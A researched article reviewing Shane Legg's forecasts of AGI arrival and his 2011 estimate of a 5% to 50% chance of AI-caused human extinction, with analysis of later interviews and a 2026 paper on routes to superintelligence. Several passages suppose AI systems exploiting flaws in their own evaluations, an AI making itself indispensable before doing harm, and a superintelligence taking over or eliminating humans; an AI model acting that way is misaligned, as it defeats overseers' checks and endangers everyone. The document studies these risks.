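# Shane Legg's estimates of existential risk from AI, 2009 to 2026

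## Shane Legg and the record of his statements

Shane Legg is a New Zealand computer scientist who co-founded the London AI company DeepMind in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014, and he is now Chief AGI Scientist of Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories. His public statements about the danger of AI begin in 2008, with his doctoral thesis and his comments on another man's blog post, and the most recent are from a newspaper interview in September 2026. The best known is from 2011, when an interviewer asked how likely it was that badly done AI would cause human extinction. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

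Legg trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American artificial intelligence companies. One of his bosses was Ben Goertzel, with whom he later popularized the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Legg came up with the phrase in 2002, according to a TIME profile from September 2023, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. While still an engineer, Legg read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, settled on a date for human-level AI, and took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university.

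From 2003 he worked at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter. Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is a study of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s for predicting the next item in a sequence, which very quickly learns to predict any sequence with a computable probability distribution. In the late 1990s Hutter combined it with decision theory to describe an agent whose actions affect what it observes next, and he proved that the agent's behaviour becomes optimal in any setting where a general agent's could. The theory assumes infinite computing power, so nobody can run AIXI as it stands. Legg thought AIXI's main use so far was as a theoretical tool for studying the properties of superintelligent machines. In the last chapter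 he turned from the mathematics to whether such machines are possible, how people might develop them, and whether building them is a good idea.

The thesis won him the $10,000 Canadian prize of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). After postdoctoral work in finance at Lugano, he moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he met another researcher, Demis Hassabis, in 2009. They founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, to build AGI and use it on humanity's problems. Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, at a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and Legg,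 who had been chief scientist since the founding, took his present title. He has also led the company's technical safety team for AGI.

### The terms

In 2023, Legg defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. In older statements he usually used the term "human-level AI", which means about the same. In 2025 he distinguished minimal AGI, which handles the cognitive tasks that most people perform, from full AGI, which covers the whole human range, including exceptional achievements. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people across most cognitive tasks.

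An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which could happen if people survived but lost any say over their future. Legg's 5% and 50% estimates are for extinction alone.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and values its makers intend. In the 2000s the people Legg argued with talked instead of Friendly AI, a term that belongs to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design an artificial mind would need to be benevolent. The two ideas overlap, but a system could be perfectly aligned with makers whose aims are bad, whereas a Friendly AI had to be good for humanity and stay that way however intelligent it became.

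The 2011 question asked for a conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Its condition was "badly done AI", which the interviewer did not define further. For example, the chance that a house burns down this year is small, but it is much larger if the kitchen is already on fire. If A is the event and B is the condition, the chance that both happen is P(A | B) × P(B), so a conditional figure gives little information about the overall danger without an estimate of how likely the condition is.

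### The interview of June 2011

That interview was published on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI risk, on 17 June 2011, three years after the university accepted Legg's thesis. The interviewer, Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, introduced Legg as a computer scientist who had worked with Hutter on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and mentioned the thesis and the prize. He did not mention DeepMind, which was then seven months old, and may not have known about it. Readers today can easily mistake the interview for the opinion of an academic with no stake in the matter. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* correctly places the interview after DeepMind's founding, though its phrase "a year after DeepMind was formed" slightly overstates the gap.

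Legg was therefore building a company when he gave his famous estimates, and it isn't obvious how that would have influenced them. A founder with investors to keep happy has reason to play down talk of extinction, but also some reason to make AGI sound close and enormously powerful. In the same interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. That would be an odd thing to volunteer if he were only promoting his company, so he most likely meant it. Still, any comparison of Legg's views before and after DeepMind has to count this interview as "after".

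The form of the exchange also limits what it can show. Kruel sent the same letter to many researchers. The standard text, given in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, opens by saying that he is not a journalist, represents no publication and wants an informal interview for a community blog. Legg was writing to a stranger, for a small audience, with time to think and no sign of a press office, all of which favour candour. But Kruel asked eight set questions and did not follow up, so vague answers stayed vague. Legg gave figures for only two of the eight, the arrival date and the chance of extinction. At some point an editor of LessWrong's page on the project, *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, described it as "unreflective, poorly thought-out". That is harsh, but it is a fair warning against treating the 5% and the 50% as the results of careful calculation.

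### What he said before the company

The evidence of Legg's earlier views is scattered across blogs and one public talk. In autumn 2008, Yudkowsky wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had come to think he must not build an AGI until he knew it was safe. Legg objected in the comments that establishing safety first was itself risky. In 2009, Legg used his own blog to criticise the Singularity Institute for betting on a single centrally coordinated design, and proposed something like a venture capital firm for AGI teams. A LessWrong post, *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, reproduces the central passage.

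Blogs are better evidence for these years than journals, because most AGI researchers Legg knew kept the subject out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. He wrote this in the discussion under his 2009 year-end post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. In the same thread, Carl Shulman, who often writes about AI risk, told him that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, strongly disagreed with his early dates for AGI. "Let's hope that he's right", Legg replied, and then explained why he doubted it. Since Legg hoped he was wrong, he probably wasn't talking up his field, at least at that moment.

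The most dramatic item in the record is a talk known mostly at second hand. On 31 October 2009 Legg spoke at Birkbeck College in London to a meeting of UKH+, a British transhumanist group, chaired by David Wood. Wood's announcement, *Machine super intelligence* (2009), includes Legg's own outline, whose last item is whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. According to Wood's write-up, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (2009), 50 people attended, and the last of the 43 slides was titled "the Halloween Scenario". It described research groups in the early 2020s running promising brain-like designs on the largest supercomputers while nobody had a practical theory of Friendly AI. Wood rightly admitted that it might be unfair to dwell on the climax, since about 100 minutes of the talk covered algorithms. But he was working from slides that Legg had put on his own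 website, so his account of the scenario is fairly reliable, even if the emphasis is partly Wood's.

*Interview with Shane Legg*, a short written interview by Despres, is undated and hosted on a wiki that anyone can edit. Legg mentions his finished thesis and an interest in financial markets, which fits his finance fellowship and suggests 2008 or 2009. He says he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety, but the problem is so tricky that he is "not expecting much". This sounds like him, but given the interview's provenance, it can do little more than support points that other sources already make.

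Even this early material is not entirely separate from Legg's later career. He gave the talk and wrote the year-end post in the year he met Hassabis, and only the thesis and the 2008 comment come from before that year. His 2009 blog post about funding shows that he was already thinking about what kind of organisation should build AGI.

### Under Google

Legg's later statements reached far more people, and he made them as an officer of a very large company. On 30 May 2023 he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of people signed it. Legg's signature shows that he thought the risk was real and was willing to have his employer's name next to his own. It doesn't show how large he thought the risk was, because someone who puts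 the chance of extinction at 1% could sign as comfortably as someone who puts it at 50%.

Papers with many authors are similarly weak evidence of Legg's own views. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025, has about thirty authors, including Legg, and any given sentence may reflect a colleague's view or a compromise.

Podcasts show Legg's views more directly. He talked at length with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023, and a podcast host can press a guest who is being vague, which Kruel did not do in 2011. However, an unscripted answer can be less precise than a written one. Legg's December 2025 appearance on Google DeepMind's own podcast deserves slightly less weight because the company published it.

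The best evidence of Legg's private belief in these years may be his conversations with job applicants. TIME reports that he used to bring up AGI and its risks with them to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told the magazine that conversations with him had led her to worry about her children's future. Legg said he wanted to find people who were comfortable thinking beyond the state of the art, so the conversations were partly a recruiting test. But he would have had little to gain by frightening future colleagues with a danger he didn't believe in.

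In the latest item, an interview with the Financial Times, Legg warned that AI capabilities must not outpace safety controls. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* summarizes the interview in a few bullet points.

| Date | Source | Form | Legg's position | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2008 | Legg, *Machine Super Intelligence* | Doctoral thesis | Doctoral student, Lugano | None for the danger |
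| Autumn 2008 | Reply to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* | Blog comment | Postdoctoral researcher | None |
| 2009 | *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* | Own blog post | Postdoctoral researcher | None for the danger |
| 31 October 2009 | Halloween talk, in Wood | Public talk | Gatsby Unit, London | Early 2020s for the scenario; no probability |
| End of 2009 | *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* | Own blog post | Gatsby Unit, London | AGI: likeliest year 2025, average 2028 |
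| Undated, probably 2008–09 | Despres | Written interview | Probably postdoctoral researcher | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s |
| 17 June 2011 | LessWrong interview | Emailed questions | Co-founder, DeepMind | AGI: 50% by 2028; extinction: 5% to 50% |
| 31 December 2011 | Year-end prediction | Own blog post | Co-founder, DeepMind | AGI: unchanged from 2009 |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Signed statement | Chief AGI Scientist, Google DeepMind | None |
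| 7 September 2023 | TIME | Magazine profile | Same | Alignment solved by 2028: 70% |
| October 2023 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | Spoken interview | Same | AGI: 50% by 2028 |
| April 2025 | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Co-authored paper | Same | None for extinction |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind's podcast | Spoken interview | Same | Minimal AGI: 50% by 2028 |
| 16 September 2026 | Financial Times, in CNA | Newspaper interview | Same | Minimal AGI: 50% by 2028 |

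Nearly all the numbers in Legg's statements are dates. He gave a probability of extinction only in the 2011 interview. The 70% he gave in 2023 is his estimate of the chance that he and others will have solved alignment by 2028.

The record also has a gap of more than eleven years, from the end of 2011 to May 2023. Legg co-authored technical work on safety in that time but seems to have given no new public estimate of the risk. Soon after Google bought DeepMind, a LessWrong member asked him for a follow-up to the 2011 interview, and the first question was whether his opinion about the risks had changed. Legg replied that he couldn't comment because the company was not doing any media at the time.

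## When human-level AI would arrive and how fast it would surpass people

Legg's most repeated forecast is a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In December 2025 Hannah Fry, the host of Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), told him that he had been "incredibly consistent" about it for over a decade. Legg agreed and said that it was on his blog from 2009. But on the blog, 2028 was the average of the years he thought possible, and he put the chance of AGI arriving by then somewhat above 50%.

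### The forecast of December 2009

Legg published *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his annual review of predictions, on 7 December 2009. For ten years he had predicted that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. This time he worked out a probability distribution over possible years. Its mode, the most likely year, was about 2025, and its mean was 2028. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He insisted that he hadn't become more pessimistic. He had noticed that he gave some probability to the 2030s, which raised the mean without changing the most likely year.

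His reasoning began with computing power. He plotted fifty years of the world's fastest computers' speeds on LINPACK, a standard test of how fast a machine solves linear equations. If the trend held, the fastest computer would do about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even with some slowing after 2020. (The first machine to pass 10^18 on this test did so in 2022.) He concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to hold back AGI. People still had to find the right algorithms, but faster computers would make the search easier and let researchers use less efficient algorithms.

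For the algorithms he looked to neuroscience, which he had spent the year learning about. He thought the brain looked like a fairly sensible design for an AGI. It seems to learn from reward by a method that machine learning researchers already used, temporal difference learning, in which a learner adjusts its prediction of future reward whenever its next prediction differs. Leading experts told him that they already had a good idea of how this system worked and would understand it within ten years. The cortex was a much harder problem, and Legg expected neuroscientists to be of little use to AGI projects there for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce a substitute, in the form of powerful models that learn layered patterns over time and can generate new examples of them. None of the several methods he thought might lead there became the main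 route, but in hindsight his description fits the language models that appeared around 2020 fairly well.

Legg's argument was stronger on hardware than on algorithms. The hardware trend was long and regular enough to yield dates, but Legg himself said that hardware was no longer the main question. For the algorithms, he had only a guess about the cortex and the confidence of some experts on reward learning. His narrow range of years therefore depended mostly on the weaker part of the argument.

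### Shulman's objection

In the first comment under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman challenged Legg's 90% figure. He asked whether most people with comparable intelligence and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would make similarly clustered predictions. He thought they probably wouldn't, so Legg needed a good explanation of why the others reached different conclusions. This objection applies even if every step of Legg's reasoning is sensible. When well-informed people disagree by decades, most of them must be wrong, and each needs some reason to think the others are the ones who are mistaken.

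Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about designing an AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. The ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect, both in whom he asked and in who studies all three subjects. That concession greatly weakens his reply, because people who think AGI is a century away don't usually work on designing it.

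Legg gave another argument to a reader who couldn't see what neuroscience had to offer. He said each finding about the brain is a hint to designers. If the brain does temporal difference learning, for example, then a working design can include it. As the hints accumulate, the space that must contain a working design "contracts exponentially". Perhaps it does, but nobody knew how large the space was to begin with, so the argument doesn't show whether the search will take ten years or fifty.

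Shulman also cited Tenenbaum, who disagreed especially with the 90% estimate. Legg answered that Tenenbaum came at the problem from cognitive science, which Legg found shaky and speculative, almost more like philosophy. He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience, and admitted he hadn't had much exposure to cognitive science. Legg was right to bet on machine learning. But Shulman was asking how sure Legg could be of his own judgment in 2009, and even a modest chance that Tenenbaum was right should have moved more of the probability beyond 2036.

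### The shape of the curve

In his end-of-year post for 2010 Legg said that the distribution was log-normal, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. He left it unchanged on 31 December 2011, on the assumption that nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. A log-normal curve is lopsided. It rises quickly to a peak and falls away slowly, with a long tail of late years, which suits an event that can't happen in the past but might take a very long time. Formally, a waiting time is log-normal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. If that bell curve has mean μ and variance σ², then:

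- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Someone who says "50% by 2028" is giving a median, the year with even odds before and after. Legg published the mode and the mean but not the median, and he didn't say what year he was counting from. If he counted from the beginning of 2010, the mode is 15 years and the mean is 18. Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ² is about 0.12 and μ is about 2.83. The median is then e^2.83, or roughly 17 years, which is near the end of 2026. The chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is then about 63%.

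The starting year is an assumption, but it can be checked against Legg's 90% range of 2018 to 2036. The shortest range that contains 90% of this curve runs from 2018 to about 2037, almost exactly what Legg wrote, so the reconstruction is probably close to the curve he used. Cutting off 5% of the probability at each end gives a later range, from about 2019 to 2040. Starting the curve in 2000 instead, soon after he first made the prediction, leaves the median near the end of 2026 but stretches the shortest range to about 2015 to 2040, which fits much worse.

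In the June 2011 interview, held between the two posts, Alexander Kruel asked Legg by what years he would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by the forecast-collecting group AI Impacts, includes the median answers of the twenty people in the series who gave all three years.

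| Chance of human-level AI | Legg's blog curve (reconstructed) | Legg in the June 2011 interview | Median of Kruel's respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Late 2020 | 2018 | 2025 |
| 50% | Late 2026 | 2028 | 2035 |
| 90% | Mid-2036 | 2050 | 2070 |

Legg's 50% date for human-level AI was about seven years earlier than the typical respondent's, and his 90% date was twenty years earlier. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts quotes a question about a machine as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, while Legg was asked only about human-level machine intelligence. Some of the other respondents may therefore have had a harder target in mind.

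Legg's two sets of figures fit each other badly. The reconstructed curve gives only a 3% or 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2018, where he told Kruel 10%, and over 99% by 2050, where he told Kruel 90%. Starting the curve in 2000 raises the 2018 figure to about 10% but leaves the 2050 figure at about 99%. A log-normal curve that passes close to the three interview dates has a σ nearly twice as large, with its peak in about 2022 and its mean in about 2033. Both forecasts assume that no catastrophe intervenes, so their conditions can't explain the difference.

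Legg probably answered Kruel from memory. The 2009 post gave 2018 as the early end of the 90% range and 2028 as the mean, and in the interview these became the 10% and 50% points. Only 2050 was new. Six months later he returned to the blog's figures and described them as unchanged, without mentioning what he had told Kruel. The blog figures are more carefully worked out, but the interview figures are closer to what Shulman had asked for, because a 10% chance that AGI takes until after 2050 allows properly for the possibility that Tenenbaum is right.

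Fry was right that the phrase "50% by 2028" goes back more than a decade, but it comes from the interview, not the 2009 post. The post gave 2028 as the mean of Legg's forecast and the interview gave it as the median, which made the even-odds date a year or two later. That is a small change for a forecast of this kind, and one would expect a founder talking up his field to move the date earlier.

### The proto-AGI forecast

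In the December 2011 post, Legg also wrote that he expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. He meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learnt rather than programmed in, that could also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, comes closest to what Legg predicted. It is one neural network that can play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It matches most of Legg's list, about two and a half years late. But it didn't process sound, and it only partly meets the condition about novel problems because it usually needed examples of a new task first. By the end of 2019 researchers had built separate systems with each of the abilities, and a determined team could perhaps have combined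 them. The forecast was nearly right, and better than most people would have managed in 2011. Legg's own company built Gato, so he had some control over whether the prediction came true.

Legg gave Kruel a looser milestone in the June interview, when Kruel asked for a sign that human-level AI would follow within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds, or a similar stream of input, and transfer what it understood from one game to another. He said only that "we'll be getting close" at that point. The milestone is hard to use as a test because he didn't say how wide the range had to be or how much transfer would count. It does show what he was looking for while DeepMind was still tiny, a few years before it became famous for a program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

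### The same year after twelve years

Legg next gave a date in public in October 2023, and it was the same one. He told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He joked that somebody would come to him in 2029 and tell him he had been wrong, so "by 2028" includes the whole of that year. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if AGI took longer, since research often runs into unexpected problems. Asked what was most likely to delay it, he said he didn't know, because all the problems he could see looked solvable with a number of years of research.

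He explained the origin of the date differently than he had in 2009. He said he had formed the belief around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, although in 2010 he had dated the prediction to 1999. The book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. That would make scalable algorithms more and more valuable, so people would probably find them, and each improvement in algorithms, data or computing power would make the other two more valuable. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI. In 2023 he thought that training on this scale had just become possible.

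The account Legg gave Patel is plausible, and the part about computing power agrees with his 2009 post. But in 2009 he wrote nothing about the quantity of data, and he wrote a great deal about the brain, which he left out of his explanation to Patel. Either he had dropped neuroscience as a reason for the date, or he was remembering his earlier reasoning in light of what had worked. His date stayed the same while his argument for it changed, which is a reason to have slightly less confidence in the argument, and probably in the date too.

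Each year that passes without AGI rules out the early part of a forecast's probability curve and shifts that probability to later years. Someone who had adopted Legg's 2009 curve and updated it only on whether AGI had arrived would have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at about 49% in October 2023, almost exactly what Legg said then. The figure would have fallen to about 35% by December 2025 and about 28% by September 2026, when Legg repeated his forecast to the Financial Times. Keeping to 50% as the deadline approached therefore meant becoming more optimistic than the old curve. He had reasons to be, since language models had improved enormously, but that makes the forecast a new judgment that happens to give the same year.

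### Minimal and full AGI

Legg's description of the 2028 milestone has also changed. In the 2009 post it was "roughly human level AGI", which he did not define. In 2011 he told Kruel that "human level" was a rather vague term, because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. In the December 2025 podcast he attached the 50% to minimal AGI, which would match the typical person. He guessed that it was about two years away, though it might be one or five. He said that full AGI, which could develop new theories in physics and compose great symphonies, would follow three to six years later, and agreed that it would come within a decade.

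The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's test for AGI. First the system has to match typical human performance on a comprehensive set of tasks. Then a team with full access to its inner workings spends months searching for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team finds one, the system isn't AGI. Legg had outlined nearly the same procedure to Patel two years earlier, so he didn't make the target easier in 2025 to keep his old date. In 2025 he added a higher level of AGI and stated explicitly that his forecast refers to the lower one.

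Under this definition, a machine doesn't need to rival an outstanding scientist, but it fails if it lacks even one ordinary human ability. In December 2025 Legg said that AI systems were poor at learning new skills over an extended period, as a person does in a new job, and unreliable at visual reasoning, such as judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away. He saw no fundamental obstacle to closing these gaps and expected research to do so over a few years.

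How far Legg's forecast has slipped depends on what he originally meant by "roughly human level". If he meant something like minimal AGI, his even-odds date has moved by a year or two since 2009. If he meant a machine that could do whatever the best people can, it has moved into the early 2030s. The word "roughly" suggests the lower bar. So does his 2009 remark that sceptics would deny that AGI had happened when it did, because they could hardly deny it if a machine were producing new physics. But he didn't say which he meant, and he may not have drawn the distinction then. He told Google DeepMind's podcast that he perhaps should have defined AGI when he proposed the term, and that people who seem to disagree about dates often turn out to be using different definitions.

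His estimate is also more definite than the one in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. Legg is the last of the fourteen authors, who also include his former doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. They define AGI much as Legg defines minimal AGI, as median human ability on most cognitive tasks. They write that AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less" but might also take longer than a few years, and that today's methods could run into their natural limits by the end of the decade. None of this contradicts a 50% chance by 2028.

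### How fast it would go beyond human level

Kruel also asked how likely it was that a human-level AGI, running at human speed with a fast internet connection, would modify itself to reach massively superhuman intelligence within hours, within days, or within five years. The question comes from an old worry, usually called an intelligence explosion, that a machine good at designing machines could improve itself, use the improvement to improve itself again, and leave people no time to react.

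Legg gave no probabilities. He expected that the people who had built and understood the first human-level system would scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would be likely to improve itself only after that. He said the speed of this process "could be very fast, could be impossible", and concluded "We just don't know". His reason for doubt was that intelligence might have strongly diminishing returns, so that even the best possible algorithm would gain very little from a lot of extra computing power.

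A simple formula shows why the answer can range so widely. Suppose a system's ability, A, improves at the rate k × A^p, where k is a constant and p measures how strongly present ability feeds into further improvement. If p is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If p is less than 1, each gain helps less with the next, and growth is slower than exponential. If p is more than 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A becomes infinite in a finite time. With p equal to 2, for example, this takes a time of 1/(k × A₀), where A₀ is the ability at the start. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so something must interrupt the process, but ability could rise a great deal first. Legg in effect declined to guess p, and nobody in 2011 had data from which to estimate it.

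By December 2025 he was much more definite about how far machines could go. He thought it absolutely clear that human intelligence was not the upper limit, just as a sprinter's legs are not the upper limit on speed. When Fry asked whether AI would reach superintelligence, he compared the brain with a data centre. The brain weighs a few pounds, runs on about 20 watts, sends signals at 100 or 200 cycles a second and moves them at about 30 metres a second. A data centre can weigh millions of pounds, draw 200 megawatts, run its channels at 10 billion cycles a second and send signals at the speed of light. The data centre's advantage is between a million and a hundred million times on all four measures.

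This is a good argument that machines could surpass people, but a weaker one about how much they would gain from extra computing power. Legg had explained part of the difficulty in the comments under his 2009 post. Slow components use much less energy, so a processor with many slow parts can do more work for the same power than one with a few fast parts, as long as the problem divides up well. The brain is an extreme case of this design, so comparing cycles per second overstates the data centre's advantage. More importantly, his doubt in 2011 was about what extra computing power would achieve, and listing how much of it a data centre has doesn't settle that.

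He seems to have kept the doubt. In the same conversation he listed as an open question whether the move from full AGI to superintelligence would happen "quickly, slowly, never". He also wondered whether there were abilities at which a superintelligence wouldn't be much better than people, perhaps because the problems are computationally too hard. He then said he thought we were going towards superintelligence, but gave no date.

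His dates for AGI do imply, though, that he thinks AI will probably take years to go from the ability of a typical person to that of an exceptional one. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If a machine of ordinary human ability could rewrite itself into a superintelligence in hours or days, as in Kruel's question, it would pass the best humans within days, and the gap between minimal and full AGI would be that short. This fits his 2011 answer, in which engineers do the first part of the work, and leaves open what happens afterwards.

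Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for superintelligence: a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have worked on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does it in perhaps a tenth of the time. They see four routes from AGI to such a system, which might combine. Developers could scale up, new kinds of algorithm could appear, large numbers of AI agents could work together as organisations do, or AI could improve itself. Scaling up is close to what Legg expected in 2011, since developers could run millions of copies of an AGI faster without understanding how to make it cleverer.

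They argue for a rapid rise by comparing the growing difficulty of research with the growth of computing power. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and they cite an estimate that keeping up the historical growth of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they also estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Once an AI can do a researcher's job, the world could run 18 times as many such researchers after little more than a year, at the same cost. Training that many people would take far longer. They note that this covers only the thinking part of research.

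Genewein and colleagues also give reasons why AI might surpass people more slowly. AI systems doing research would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips. Improvement loops often level off, as they did with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A system that improves itself also needs a reliable way to tell whether it has improved, and nobody has a good test of general ability beyond human level. Without one, the system may learn to exploit flaws in the test it has and get no better at anything else. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it is one of the most plausible practical barriers.

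The paper goes beyond what Legg told Kruel on two points. In 2011 he described a sequence, with people first and the machine afterwards, but Genewein and colleagues think weak forms of the loop are already running before AGI exists, because AI systems help to write research code, design chips and search for better algorithms. They also think people can learn how steep the curve is by measuring it. They propose that researchers track how much of AI research AI does, and look for regularities that would let them predict from the early stages where self-improvement will level off. They say it is unclear whether self-improvement will matter much for the step from AGI to superintelligence, because people understand the dynamics poorly.

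## The 2011 estimate of the chance of human extinction

Legg wouldn't put a probability on how fast a human-level machine might improve itself, but in the same interview he gave two for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He seems never to have given another in public, so people who want to know how worried a founder of Google DeepMind is still cite this one. Legg was answering a narrower question from Kruel, and he hedged heavily, but people usually quote his answer as his estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

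### The question

AI Impacts counts 37 people in Kruel's series, which started in 2011 and went on for a year or two. They included Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, and many AI researchers who had no particular interest in AGI. Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, explained in his form letter that he wanted to estimate how aware academics were of risks from AI and how they saw them. He offered background reading only to people who asked for it, so the answers reflect what researchers already thought, and some had probably not thought about the subject for long.

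"What probability do you assign to the possibility of negative/extremely negative consequences", Kruel asked Legg, "as a result of badly done AI?" Underneath, he restated the question in symbols and defined his terms:

- P(negative consequences | badly done AI), where "negative" means human extinction
- P(extremely negative consequences | badly done AI), where "extremely negative" means that humans suffer

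Kruel treated suffering as worse than extinction, which makes sense if he had in mind a very long future full of misery.

Kruel did not at first define "badly done" or set a deadline for the extinction. He twice asked LessWrong's readers to help him improve his questions, the first time for a letter to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who never replied. In his letter to Nils Nilsson of Stanford, another AI pioneer, Kruel defined "badly done" as an AGI that could modify itself and was not provably non-dangerous, and he dropped the part about suffering. In the final version, he asked about extinction within 100 years.

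The question Legg answered included neither the definition nor the deadline. AI Impacts summarizes the series using the wording that includes the definition, so a reader who goes from the summary to Legg's figures could easily think he answered a more precise question than he did.

### What Legg answered

Legg began by objecting that it "depends a lot on how you define things". He then said that human extinction would probably occur eventually and that technology would likely play a part. This gives little information about the risk from AI, because Kruel had set no deadline and almost any species dies out over a long enough time.

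Legg's remark that humanity will probably die out eventually is consistent with a very low risk in any one year. If the chance of extinction from all causes were one in a million each year, the chance over a million years would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Legg also did not single out AI in the remark, where "technology" could mean nuclear weapons or engineered diseases as well.

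He then said the question could mean extinction "within a year of something like human level AI" or extinction within a million years. The 5% and the 50% apply only to the year after human-level AI. He said "I don't know" before giving them and "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this" after.

Read literally, the one-year limit leaves out an AI that spends a decade making itself indispensable before it does any harm. The figures also cover only extinction, not a permanent loss of control. On that reading, Legg's total for existential risk from AI should have been higher than the figures he gave. But he may have meant "soon afterwards", since he mentioned the year only for contrast with a million, and Kruel didn't ask him to clarify.

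The estimate also depends on when the year starts. In 2011 Legg spoke only of "something like" human-level AI. If the year starts with what he now calls minimal AGI, it ends well before any machine matches the best human scientists, and extinction seems much less likely in that year than in the year after full AGI. So even if his views on risk haven't changed, these figures and his 2028 date for minimal AGI don't imply that he sees a 5% to 50% chance of extinction by 2029.

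He was more confident about suffering, and thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely. He thought a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of humans would do it "pretty efficiently", and he didn't think people would deliberately design machines to maximise human suffering.

These are good reasons to doubt that a machine would torment people out of malice or by design, but people could suffer in other ways. A government could use a perfectly obedient AI to oppress its population for a very long time. A machine that was indifferent to people might find some of them useful and keep them in bad conditions. Legg's argument about efficiency applies only to a machine that is trying to get rid of everyone. One reader of the interview made a similar objection to the extinction figures, arguing that an intelligent machine would preserve some humans because they are an important piece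 of history and could teach it about other civilisations. That seems a weak reason to expect survivors, but an AI could take over without everyone dying, and Legg gave a probability only for extinction.

### Badly done AI, or any human-level AI

Kruel asked for the chance of human extinction if someone builds AI badly, but Legg left out the words "badly done" when he restated the event. The 5% and the 50% could therefore be the chance of extinction given badly built AI or given human-level AI of any kind.

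There is a fairly strong case for reading Legg's answer as conditional. Kruel stated the condition in words and again in symbols, and people don't usually repeat the condition when they answer a conditional question. Legg also went straight on to talk about a machine that decides to get rid of us, so he was clearly thinking of AI that had gone wrong.

Legg had just complained about definitions, so he may instead have been replacing Kruel's question with one he found clearer. He would have had trouble estimating anything that depended on "badly done" without knowing what it meant. He was probably answering the question as Kruel asked it, but four or five sentences are too few to prove this.

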